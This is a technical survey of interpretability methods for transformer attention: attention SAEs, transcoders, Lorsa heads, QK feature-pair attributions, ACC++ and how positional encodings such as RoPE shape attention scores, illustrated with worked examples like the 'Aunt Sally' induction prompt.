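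In GPT-2 Small, these SAEs had an average of 3 to 21 active features, depending on the layer. Replacing the attention output with its reconstruction recovered 76 to 99% of the loss increase that deleting the output would cause. The researchers inspected 30 features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. Results were weaker for the one layer they tested in the larger Gemma 2B, with 90 active features, 75% of the loss recovered and 66% of the features interpretable.

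The features roughly show what heads carry. Some track the immediate context, such as the current sentence being a question, and others track the general subject, such as pets. A third group performs induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before. If a word came just before "board" earlier in the text, one such feature promotes "board" when that word appears again. The model does the same with "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt.

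In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined attention-output SAEs with a cross-layer transcoder. The resulting graphs showed at which layer and position attention had acted, but this helped the researchers less than they had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were ones a reader could have guessed. They also can't be assigned to fixed heads, because different heads can contribute to the same feature on different prompts.

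Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn where information comes from, where it goes and which heads move it. An encoder first computes the feature's activation f(j) at every source position j. The feature then moves these activations with a weighted combination of the model's own attention patterns:

activation at position i = Σⱼ (Σ_h c_h · A_h(i, j)) · f(j)

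Here c_h is the feature's learned weight for head h, and A_h(i, j) is that head's attention from i to j. A decoder then writes the result into the stream at position i. Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 2 at "Sally" and a weight of 0.5 for each of two heads. If the heads' attention from the last "Aunt" to "Sally" is 0.6 and 0.4, the feature's activation at that "Aunt" is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 2 = 1.

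In multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model, induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. Other features with similar head weights tended to share a role, such as predicting delimiters. One feature moved information from surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain those patterns.

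Kamath and colleagues nevertheless chose SAEs on the residual stream, because with the other two kinds of node, reconstruction errors built up in the stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. A residual-stream SAE instead makes a new approximation of the whole vector at each layer.

Between two residual-stream features, however, an edge through the MLP is no longer linear, because it again depends on the slopes of thousands of neurons. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such edges may be hard to interpret or may describe only the prompt at hand. A concept that stays in the stream also needs a new node at every layer, which brings back the long chains that cross-layer transcoders had removed.

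### Head loadings

With nodes at every layer, Kamath and colleagues can divide the attention part of each edge among the heads of a single layer. They compute it as

Σ_h aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · A_h(pₛ, pₜ)

where vₛ and vₜ are the decoder vectors of the two SAE features, and pₛ and pₜ are their positions. Each term in the sum is the head loading of one head. The target uses its decoder vector rather than its encoder vector because the researchers treat an SAE's encoder only as a tool for estimating activations, not as part of the model's computation.

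The formula also multiplies by the target's activation aₜ, which the transcoder edge leaves out. This changes the scale of the loadings but not each head's share. If the target in the earlier table has an activation of 3, the loadings become 1.8, 1.2, 0 and −0.6, and head A still accounts for 75% of the total (1.8 out of 2.4).

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the loadings show that a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally" and to the logit. Another set acts earlier and moves information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" beside it, where a "last token was Aunt" feature becomes active. This second set is also small, and it carries nearly all the strong edges between those two words.

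The researchers stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally" by intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally" when they normally would not.

In some graphs, a reader mainly needs to know which heads carry the edges. Kamath and colleagues asked the model to say yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow, and then to the statement that it is red. The true statement activated a "plausible properties of things" feature, and the false one activated a "discordant statements" feature. Both features received strong edges from rather similar noun features at "banana", so the sources did not explain the difference. However, the head loadings showed that different sets of heads carried the edges for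 the two statements. Scaling the output of just one of these heads could reverse the model's answer.

### When one function uses several heads

A list of heads explains an edge only if each head has a clear role, and most heads seem to have several roles. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads had multiple unrelated roles. A single function can also span several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that each take part in many features. It can make a head's attention pattern misleading, because part of the pattern may serve functions unrelated to the edge.

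Jermyn and colleagues tested the idea by training multi-token transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. These transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features as the ordinary version to reach the same error. Their features also attended more often between words with no apparent connection. Some loss is unsurprising, since features in the ordinary version can use one head or many. The researchers treat the result as moderate evidence.

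They also found signs that functions extend across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error. Methods that examine one layer at a time would split such a function.

### Replacing the attention layer

If the original heads are poor units, researchers can train better ones. Jermyn and colleagues first tried training a replacement layer of many simple heads to imitate the original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the training problems and concluded that the approach was probably possible but not easy.

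He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed a version called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). They belong to OpenMOSS, an interpretability team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Like a transcoder, Lorsa reads a layer's input and learns to predict its output. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o. The activation of a head at position i is

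zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (w_v · xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the Lorsa head's own attention weight. Only the heads with the largest activations write to the stream, each adding zᵢ · w_o. The terms of the sum show how much each earlier position contributed.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | 6,144 | 32,768 |
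| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa heads are convenient nodes. An edge into a head is aₛ · Aᵢⱼ · (w_v · dₛ), and a direct edge from the head to a later feature is zᵢ · (w_o · eₜ). Everything that multiplies the source's activation is fixed except the attention weight Aᵢⱼ.

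In a comparison of training settings, Lorsa left 11.2 to 12.4% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. The highest figure came from reusing the original query and key weights without further training, so Lorsa benefits from learning its own attention patterns. SAEs trained on the same layers generally had lower errors, but their task is easier because they reconstruct the vector they receive.

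Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features of attention outputs. He et al. had GPT-4o describe each head or feature from examples, then use the description to predict its behaviour on other text. They ran 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, covering both activations and the positions that contributed to them. Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

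The researchers also traced the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M back to the original ones. About half drew at least 90% of their output from a single original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that only about 25% span several heads. One Lorsa head that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads in the same layer. These results support attention superposition, but they depend on how Lorsa divides the layer, and another method might divide it differently.

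When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three. For the second number, the corresponding heads respond to numbers from 55 to 99, numbers from 38 to 63, and a last digit of 2, which leaves only 62. Other Lorsa heads carry a topic, such as the presidency, from a few keywords to all the words that follow.

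Restricting each head to one output direction splits a broad function like induction into many narrow heads, including separate ones for last names, for abbreviations and for the token "ve". Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural choice for the number of output dimensions by grouping features that use the same combination of heads. The groups ranged smoothly from small to large, so no single number is likely to suit every function.

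The Lorsa heads are also not fully independent. Each group of 64 heads in Pythia-160M, or 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, shares one set of query and key weights, so all the heads in a group have the same attention pattern, even when their roles seem unrelated. He and colleagues shared the weights to keep the number of parameters manageable, because performance fell sharply when they instead gave the weights fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

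Most Lorsa heads never became active, and SAEs on attention outputs had the same problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to the fact that attention outputs, by their measure, effectively fill only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Features that start in random directions may therefore point largely along dimensions in which attention outputs vary little.

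Wang and colleagues initialised the features within the occupied dimensions and used an optimiser suited to sparse activations. In an SAE with a million features for Llama-3.1-8B, the share of inactive features fell from 87% to below 1%. The new initialisation also reduced the number of inactive Lorsa heads and improved Lorsa's reconstruction. They caution that they have not established exactly how the missing dimensions lead to inactive features.

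### Attention and MLP nodes in one graph

A single graph can include both attention and MLP layers once each has a sparse replacement. OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models (CRMs) in February 2026, according to the release notes of *Llamascopium*, its software library for training sparse dictionaries. A CRM replaces the MLPs with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate CRM graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The Lorsa modules for this model have about 16,000 heads per layer, of which 64 are active per token.

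In a CRM graph of the Aunt Sally prompt, "Sally" features would connect to Lorsa nodes at the last "Aunt", and those nodes would connect to "say Sally". Every step through attention has its own node, so no edge hides a sequence of heads, and the MLP edges stay linear. However, a CRM approximates every attention layer and every MLP, and the errors can build up. Kamath and colleagues preferred residual-stream SAEs because of this risk.

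Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. Selecting a triangle shows the individual features and pairs of features that contributed most to that head's attention from one position to another.

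## Why a head attends where it does: interactions between pairs of features

Head loadings show which heads carried information from "Sally" to the last "Aunt", but not why those heads attended to "Sally". To find out, researchers split a head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from (the query side) and one at a position it could attend to (the key side).

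### Splitting a score into pairs

Leaving out the usual constant, the score is x_qᵀW_QKx_k, where x_q and x_k are the vectors at the two positions and W_QK is the product W_QᵀW_K. With an SAE, we can write each vector as a sum of features:

x_q = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b + e_q

x_k = Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ + b + e_k

Here aᵢ and cⱼ are feature activations, dᵢ and dⱼ are decoder vectors, b is the SAE's bias, and e_q and e_k are the reconstruction errors. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed, so we can multiply out the two sums:

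score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼwᵢⱼ + terms with a bias or an error

wᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀW_QKdⱼ

The pair weight wᵢⱼ is the same on every prompt, like a virtual weight, and only the activations change. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions and list them by size. If the model normalises the vectors first, they apply a linear version of the normalisation to each feature so that the terms add up to the score.

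The bias terms can matter a lot. When the query-side bias pairs strongly with a key feature, the head attends more to tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which split scores in this way, found an early head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets from any token, mainly because of a bias. Through this head, opening brackets activate an "inside square brackets" feature and closing brackets suppress it.

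This example uses invented numbers for a head at the last "Aunt". The active features on the query side are "a name comes next" (strength 2) and "talking about a relative" (strength 1). At "Sally", the key features are "first name" (strength 3) and "name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 1). Each cell is the product of the two strengths and the pair weight.

| Query feature | "First name" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" |
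|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| "Talking about a relative" | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

The score for "Sally" is 3 + 0 − 0.6 + 1 = 3.4. The largest term pairs "a name comes next" with "first name", but this alone doesn't show that the head attends to "Sally" because it is a name.

### Competition between positions

Whether that conclusion is right depends on the other positions. Suppose the text also mentions a family friend called Tom. "Tom" has the same "first name" feature, which again contributes 3 and −0.6, and a "family friend" feature that adds 0.6 through "talking about a relative", so its score is 3.0. If these are the only two positions, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.60 and "Tom" a weight of 0.40.

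The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

log(A₁/A₂) = score₁ − score₂

Any term that appears in both scores cancels out of their difference. Here the difference is 0.4, which comes entirely from the 1 that "name of an aunt or uncle" adds at "Sally" and the 0.6 that "family friend" adds at "Tom". The large term explains why the head attends more to names than to other words, but not why it attends more to "Sally" than to "Tom". Terms that pair a query feature with the key-side bias cancel out between any two positions, apart from small differences in normalisation.

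The result of an intervention can depend on where we make it. If we remove "a name comes next" from the query, both scores drop by 3 and the weights stay at 0.60 and 0.40. If we instead remove "first name" from "Sally" alone, its score drops to 1.0 and its weight to 0.12. This shows that the head needs the feature to attend to "Sally", but it would also need it to attend to "Tom". Removing "name of an aunt or uncle" lowers the weight of "Sally" to 0.35, so "Tom" now gets more attention than "Sally".

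Kamath and colleagues concede that their method explains the attention scores but not the competition between them. They can compute all the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but someone still has to inspect them by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else.

### Induction with "Aunt Sally"

For the real Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues examined the heads that carry the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally" and to the logit. The feature pairs suggested that these heads combine two heuristics: attending to any name, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles.

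To test this, the researchers scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the original vector. Removing the features stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" therefore depended on features that a frozen-attention graph doesn't connect to that edge.

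The heads that write the "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally" attend back to the first "Aunt" because "first name" features on the query side pair with "title preceding name" features on the key side. The key-side features also respond to other titles, such as "Mr." The 2024 study of GPT-2 Small found the same kind of pairing in a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", an induction head attended to the first "M" because a "Web" feature paired with a feature for "the previous token was Web".

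A head can match on several things at once. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side pair with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides pair with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. If the head compared one combined direction on each side, the cross terms would be strong too, so it must make at least two separate comparisons. Kamath and colleagues also found a query-side bias towards names in general, and they call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

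Neither prompt contains a second aunt, so the experiments don't show how the heads would distribute attention between two. Token position probably affects this, but this analysis leaves it out.

### Multiple choice

Claude 3.5 Haiku was also asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B". The frozen-attention graph had an edge from "B" features at the option's label to the "B" logit. This edge explains how the model produced the letter but not how it chose among the options.

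Kamath and colleagues found that a fairly small set of heads carried the edges. On the key side, these heads' attention scores depended on "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. On the query side, one contribution came from a bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers all the time. Another came from a feature that *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question".

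The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some tests also added them to option A or option C. The model's answer changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the heads select an answer by finding the one that earlier layers have marked as correct.

The feature pairs explain how the model looks up the answer, but they explain little about how earlier layers mark 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from "end of World War 2" features in the question, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other positions.

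### Is a banana yellow?

The graphs for the statements that a banana is yellow and that it is red differed mainly in which heads carried the edges from "banana". Kamath and colleagues call the heads active for the true statement "concordance heads" and those active for the false one "discordance heads".

The concordance and discordance heads both compare the colour on the query side with "banana" features on the key side. Yellow paired with banana raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. Red does the reverse. The head that attends then writes either a "plausible properties" or a "discordant statements" feature, and the model outputs "yes" or "no".

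To test this, the researchers took the true statement and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement and every aspect has to match, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

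The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 is active at "23", and it pairs positively with "5" in the concordance heads. When 6 replaces 5, the signs reverse. The researchers saw no clear evidence that the model calculates 18 + 5, or recalls the colour of bananas, before making the comparison. The model may therefore use different mechanisms to check an answer and to produce one. The frozen graph could not have shown this because the check takes place in the attention scores.

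The heads' weights support this account without reference to any features. When two positions both contain an eigenvector of W_QK, the attention score rises if its eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative. The eigenvalues skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues have not yet established which kinds of properties these heads can check.

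### The same heads on other text

A description based on one prompt may cover only a small part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for browsing a head's attention across a large dataset, and used it to revisit one of the heads behind the multiple-choice answer. None of the texts where the head attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the cases they examined, including sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended to and copied content that earlier layers had marked as relevant.

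The features involved differ from case to case. For example, the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. But Luger and colleagues found that the head's key weights map the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one broad function, but they looked at only a handful of examples and could not state the function precisely enough to test it.

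For other heads, the feature pairs clearly explain attention that the tokens alone would not. One head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line pairs with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, but the QK circuit matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

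Feature pairs from individual examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second token to the first. The feature pairs were consistent with the head doing this for every such year. But when Luger and colleagues tested the years individually, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

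### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that hold across prompts. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and tried to use the features in the head's input to predict when the SAE's features become active.

One simple kind of rule is a skip-gram, such as "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'". This rule requires a positive pair weight between the key feature (the city) and the query feature ("speaks"), so that the head attends to the city. The key feature must also promote the output feature ("English") through the OV circuit.

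The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary of 30,000 features has 900 million pairs for every head. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept 100 key features and the 100 best query features for each key feature, which left 10,000 pairs. They ranked these pairs either by their weights or by a gradient computed on a small set of texts. Ranking by gradient identified more of the cases in which the output feature was active, using fewer pairs, but it also produced more false positives.

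About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well. The test was fairly easy because it compared texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. The rules worked worst in later layers, where features usually depend on more context than a single pair can express.

The method also assumes that a head moves the content of the same feature that attracts its attention. This assumption often fails. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and then copy its meaning. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the "name of aunt/uncle" features help attract attention, while "Sally" features carry the name.

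### Inhibition

A feature can suppress an output by attracting attention to a different position. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. One output feature in GPT-2 Small responds to "com" when "://" appears earlier, as in a web address. If "twitter" is also in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the output feature weakens. The pair that contains "twitter" has a large positive weight, so it would not appear in a list of negative terms.

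To find such distractors, the researchers looked for key features that attract more attention than the one in the skip-gram rule but oppose the output feature. The reported share of features with distractors ranges from over a quarter in the first layer to a majority of skip-gram features overall. In actual text, 5 to 25% of the examples that matched a rule contained the distractor. For first-layer features, adding the distracting word to the start of texts weakened the output feature, and each extra copy weakened it further. This method automates part of the search for inhibition, but only for the strongest pair of each output feature.

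Competition also allows a head to count. If some positions promote an output feature and others oppose it, the result depends on how many of each there are. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small whose activation tends to rise with the number of times "games" appears in the text, a pattern that no single pair of positions would show.

Negative pair weights produce a more direct kind of inhibition. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between places and people, with no obvious pattern. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

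The head attends to the city outside the country because its QK circuit lowers the scores of the cities inside it. In the residual stream, the directions for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero.

This mechanism was hard to find in ordinary text, partly because the relevant feature may be unrelated to the token where it appears. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" where an earlier head had written Zambian features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the mismatch between countries affects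 the attention but doesn't fully determine it. The researchers think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

They also studied one key position at a time, so they would have missed any rule that depends on competition between positions. For example, a head could attend to one kind of word if it is present and to a second kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. They do not know how often heads do this.

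### Query and key roles from the weights alone

Since the pair weights don't depend on the prompt, researchers can study them without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng passed every SAE feature through the query and key weights of the next layer's heads and computed the score for each pair. To simulate competition for attention, they applied softmax across all the features a query feature could attend to, treating each as a separate position.

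A "query specialist" is a feature that, in at least one head, gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten key features. A "key hub" is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention of the ten query features that attend to it most. Both kinds occur at every depth in the two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these features specialise in only a few heads.

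Real positions contain many features at once, so the simulated competition could be misleading. Liu and Deng therefore removed individual features on prompts that activated them strongly, and compared the effect with that of removing another feature of similar size at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed the chosen head's attention more in at least 93% of pairs, with typical ratios from 43 to over 2,000. Removing a key hub did so in at least 88% of pairs, with typical ratios from 9 to 37. The weights are useful for finding features that influence attention, but they don't show which position a head will attend to in a given text.

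A score is meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same softmax, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the attention weights unchanged. The average combined score is strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and negative in almost every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but this does not mean that Llama's heads attend less.

In Gemma 2, features that promote a coherent group of output tokens tend to have lower attention scores than other features. Some features that promote a seemingly meaningless set of tokens may therefore serve mainly to direct attention.

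### Methods without a feature dictionary

Splitting scores into SAE features leaves a remainder in the error terms, and the dictionary may not contain the features that a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find the relevant directions from the queries and keys themselves. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks about, and compute

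ΔC = average of qkᵀ where the property matches − average of qkᵀ where it does not

Here q and k are a head's query and key vectors. Anything the two averages share cancels out, and the singular vectors of ΔC give the query and key directions for the property. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

Researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping these components between the keys of two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads must also use other information.

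They also gave the model prompts with nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box contained a certain object. Some heads used both the object's place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Changing either component moved some of the attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it.

The method can split a query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and the three scores add up exactly to the original score. The remainder's score shows how much the chosen properties leave unexplained. But a researcher has to know in advance which properties to look for. In tests on small trained heads, the method also failed to recover the correct number of dimensions when a head had too few dimensions to store its properties separately.

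*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that takes its directions from the singular value decomposition of W_QK and so needs neither a dictionary nor a list of properties. The decomposition expresses W_QK as a sum of terms, each pairing a query direction with a key direction. Each candidate, called a signal, is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of these directions.

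ACC++ accounts for competition directly by measuring each signal's effect on the attention weight after softmax. It ranks the signals by integrated gradients, then removes them one at a time, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. In the invented example with Sally and Tom, a signal on the query side that raises both scores by 3 would get no credit. ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the earlier heads that wrote the selected signals, which produces a graph for the whole prompt.

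An earlier version, ACC, used a linear approximation of softmax and selected components and directions separately. The table compares the average number of edges on prompts that ask for the recipient of an object. The last column shows how many ACC++ signals passed an interpretability test.

| Model | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
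| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the test, a language model described each signal based on texts where it was strong, and a judge model tried to use the description to tell such texts from random ones. A signal passed if the judge did significantly better than chance, which is a fairly lenient standard. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals failed in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

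A model can use the same heads on two prompts but different signals, a difference that a list of heads would not show. In GPT-2 Small, the same head copies the recipient's name whether that name comes first or second in the opening sentence. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head attends to that name. When the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A multilingual model likewise used many of the same components but partly different signals for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

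ACC++ does not trace what made an MLP write a signal, so its graphs stop where a transcoder graph would continue. The threshold is also a rule of thumb. Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions of the signals as suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Reducing the number of scores to explain

All these methods explain one head at one pair of positions, but a single edge can depend on dozens of heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that number by changing the model. They added a gate to every pair of positions in every head, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to that of the original model.

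In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The researchers also trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge took about 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. Computing a graph's attributions took several minutes instead of several hours.

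The gates don't remove competition between positions, because the model applies softmax to all the scores before it applies the gates. A position with a closed gate therefore still takes weight away from the others. As with models that have no normalisation, the graph also describes an altered model, which may not attend for the same reasons as the original.

Draye and colleagues compared one case in the sparse GPT-2 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", whereas the original GPT-2 needed more than forty. The keys of these five heads depended on "opposite" and "large" features, and the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed tokens. This agrees only partly with what Kamath and colleagues found for the French version of the prompt in Claude, though Draye and colleagues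 say the two results agree. In Claude, the "opposite" features were on the query side, and suppressing them made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of its opposite, "large".

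## How token position shapes the connections

The feature pairs behind the Aunt Sally prompt explain attention by what the tokens mean, but attention also depends on where the tokens are. Without position information, a head would treat a name one word back the same as a name a hundred words back. Models encode position in two main ways. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and this vector can appear as a node in a graph. Most recent models instead rotate the queries and keys according to position, so the weight between two features depends on the distance between their tokens.

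### Position as a vector

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first block. With e for the embedding, p for the position vector and W for W_QK, and leaving out normalisation, the score of a first-layer head for current position i and source position j is

score = eᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWeⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ

The first term depends only on the two words. The second depends on the current word and the position being attended to, and the third depends on the current position and the word being attended to. The last depends only on the two positions. This is the same expansion into pairs as before, with position now included among the features.

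Friedman and colleagues found features for single token positions in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The query features that paired most strongly with a key feature for "Both" included one for position 69 and one for position 81. With features this narrow, even a simple rule like "attend to the previous token" needs a separate pair of features for every position. The position features in the LIB graph of GPT-2 changed smoothly along the text, so a few of them could express the same rule.

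Content and position terms add in the attention score, and softmax exponentiates that score, so the position term multiplies the effect of the content term. Suppose a head attends from "then" to "If", and this content pair adds 2 to the score of every earlier "If". A position pair adds 1 for an "If" five tokens back and −3 for one sixty tokens back. The scores are 3 and −1, so the nearer "If" gets e⁴, or about 55, times as much attention. Based on the content pair alone, both would get equal attention. Friedman and colleagues mention this possibility as a gap in their own rules.

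Some models, such as BLOOM, use a simpler scheme called ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty does not depend on the features, so it adds no nodes to the graph and leaves the pair weights unchanged.

### Position as a rotation

Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 all use rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into two-dimensional vectors, each in its own plane, and rotates each vector by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate in each plane. Only the difference between the rotations remains in the dot product of a query and a key, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

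Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the score as a sum of cosines, one for each plane. Applied to a pair of features, their formula gives

wᵢⱼ(τ) = Σ_c |q_c| |k_c| cos(φ_c + θ_c τ)

where τ is the distance in tokens and q_c and k_c are the arrows that the two features produce in plane c. θ_c is the angle by which the plane turns per token, and φ_c is the angle between the arrows before any rotation. The table shows the cosine for three planes.

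| Distance | θ = 1, φ = 0 | θ = 1, φ = −1 | θ = 0.01, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −0.91 | −0.15 | 1.00 |

In the first plane, the same two features raise the attention score at distance 0 and lower it at distance 3. In the example prompt, "Sally" is six words before the last "Aunt", so a pair of features in this plane would raise the score. With three more words in between, the pair would lower the score almost as much. A head that has to find a name at any distance therefore needs slow planes like the third. The second plane peaks at distance 1, as a previous-token head requires. It would peak again about six tokens further back, but a real head adds up many planes with different speeds, so the later peaks can largely cancel.

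A RoPE model adds no position vector to the residual stream, so position has no node of its own at the start of the graph. The weight between two features also depends on the distance between their tokens. If we compute dᵢᵀW_QKdⱼ without the rotation, as in the previous section, we get the weight only for distance 0.

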